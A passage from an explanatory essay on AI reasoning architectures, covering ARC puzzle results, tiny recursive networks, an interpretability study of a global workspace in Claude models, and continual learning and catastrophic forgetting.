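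With the better memory, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that it can work out unfamiliar rules from little experience, the ability Chollet designed the tests to measure. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are small, behave the same way every time and have fixed goals, all of which are rare in a new job.

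### Small networks built for puzzles

ARC puzzles have also been the best showcase for the opposite approach, a tiny, purpose-built network. *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks* (2025), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, describes a network even smaller than VARC, the vision network that learned ARC puzzles as pictures. It keeps a draft answer and a set of numbers used as scratch paper. It updates the scratch paper several times, uses it to improve the draft, and then repeats the whole process, so that running a small network many times takes the place of having many layers.

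On the first two versions of ARC-AGI, it beat several language models thousands of times larger. It also learned to solve difficult Sudokus and mazes. Like VARC, it can infer rules without any knowledge of language, and its results suggest that building in repeated revision is useful.

However, the tiny network's results are weak evidence that general reasoning needs a whole architecture. The network has to be trained on each kind of puzzle, with many altered copies of the examples, and the version that solves Sudokus can't solve mazes. It can't read a question or use what it learned for anything else. As with VARC, part of its score reflects its designer's knowledge of the test. Language models needed enormous amounts of training to handle such a wide range of tasks, and nobody has yet shown that a tiny network can do the same with less.

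### A workspace that nobody designed

Some structure may arise inside a language model without anyone adding it. The evidence draws on *global workspace theory*, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors, for tasks such as seeing, moving and understanding language, which mostly work separately and outside awareness. A little information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all of them can read it. For example, someone walking home can avoid a lamp post without thinking about it, but remembering that there is no milk can change their route, what they say on the phone and their plans for breakfast.

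In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later, on average across 1,000 varied texts. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at once, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

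One test asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such two-step questions, replacing the unstated middle step changed the answer as expected 70% of the time in the two larger models tested and 54% of the time in the smallest of the three.

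In another test, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish, replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", and asked questions about the passage's language. The model said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Evidently the model used information about the language from outside the workspace for routine writing, but used the workspace when a question required applying that information to a new purpose.

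Removing the most active patterns gave a similar result. In the strongest version of this experiment, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions on facts. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. This helps explain why written working and a harness with a good memory are so useful, since both store intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold in a small internal workspace. When the model read a list of unrelated words, that workspace held only about six of them at a time.

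In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's main developers, call the finding a landmark. They stress that the workspace emerged in training without anyone imposing it. They also note that the model already has it before the later training that turns it into an assistant, which would mean that text prediction alone produced it. In Hyperon, by contrast, Goertzel and his colleagues deliberately built a shared memory. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that any system that has to chain steps and reuse results may develop a workspace, whether through evolution or training.

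The resemblance to the brain is incomplete. The brain's workspace keeps information active through loops of connections, whereas activity in a language model passes through the layers once for each word it produces. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of a shared workspace, but not of the clearly separate, specialised modules that are supposed to share it. Their method can detect only patterns that correspond to single words or parts of words, which may make the model's thinking look more like language than it is. They studied their own company's models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes reproducing a small example on an open one.

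These cautions don't undermine the experiments in which changing one pattern changed the answer. A network trained to predict text developed a part that does something like what designers of whole architectures thought they would have to build.

### An architecture or a predictor with supports

A supporter of holistic design can point out that today's systems have acquired much of what the designers asked for. They have rewards as goals, managed memory, tools, and sometimes separate programs for searching and checking. Pure text prediction included none of these, and scores fall steeply without some of them. On this reading, developers have been rebuilding a cognitive architecture one part at a time while believing they were only scaling up a predictor.

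In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) regard written working, document retrieval and training on human feedback as patches on a faulty design. They judge a design by whether it guarantees *systematicity*. For example, a person who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, but nothing in a neural network's design guarantees this. They compare the patches to the extra assumptions astronomers added to preserve the theory that the Sun circles the Earth, and they propose a design that separates reasoning, purpose and memory.

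The argument by Eponon and colleagues has two weaknesses. It relies on the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who showed that symbolic systems don't guarantee systematicity either. A program can have symbols for John, Mary and loving, and still have rules that let it write "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". The argument also concerns what a design guarantees, while most people want to know what a system can do. Eponon and colleagues cite the difficulty of ARC puzzles as a sign that the missing guarantee matters in practice, but the 2026 scores on those puzzles have largely removed that evidence.

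The opposite reading is that the additions are light supports for a general predictor. This fits the harness best, because a harness that only preserves the model's own reasoning adds nothing about how to reason, and the same one works for every game. It fits reinforcement learning less well, because that changes the model's weights and can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

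Even so, the additions have little in common with the designs that Hutter, Schmidhuber and Goertzel proposed. Developers added rewards and memory late, to a model that could already do a bit of almost everything, and they let it develop its own way of reasoning. The proof checker comes closest to built-in reasoning, but it works only in a narrow field. The three researchers were right that prediction alone would leave important things out, but they seem to have overestimated how much of the rest people would have to design.

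The Darwin Gödel Machine also supports this mixed view, since a language model redesigned the software around itself and its scores rose. If models can write that software, as they can write their own maze solvers, it may matter a great deal without needing a human to design it.

### Learning that lasts

The strongest remaining case for a new architecture rests on *continual learning*, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills without losing old ones. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, which Dehaene and Naccache count among the main differences between Claude and a person. Astra can learn the rules of a game within a few dozen moves, but unless someone saves its notes, it has to learn them again the next day.

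Saved notes solve part of the problem. An office system can record that invoices go to Priya and that the printer needs restarting after a power cut. Within a session, a language model's memory is in one way better than a person's, because it can use distant parts of the text as directly as recent ones. But much of what people learn at work is hard to write down. Experienced editors notice that a paragraph is in the wrong place before they can explain why, and a colleague doesn't acquire that judgement by reading their notes.

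To store such a skill, the system would probably have to change its weights. But the same weights serve many skills, so training on a new one can overwrite the others, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. For example, the copy of Qwen that imitated mathematics solutions saw its average on tasks needing little reasoning fall from 45.7 to 21.1.

Eponon and colleagues cite experiments in which networks with separate modules forgot less than undivided networks, including one in which both had the same capacity. These experiments support their design better than the argument about guarantees does, because developers can measure forgetting. Schmidhuber's remedies for forgetting, retesting old skills in PowerPlay and retraining ONE on recordings of them, get slower as the number of skills grows.

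Forgetting isn't inevitable in an undivided network, however. The copy of Qwen trained by reinforcement learning had the same architecture and trained on the same mathematics problems, yet its average on those tasks rose to 53.2. A better training method might therefore do what seemed to require a new design. But one round of training on one subject is an easy test. An assistant that worked in an office for ten years would need thousands of rounds, on subjects nobody had chosen in advance and mostly without a program to check its answers.
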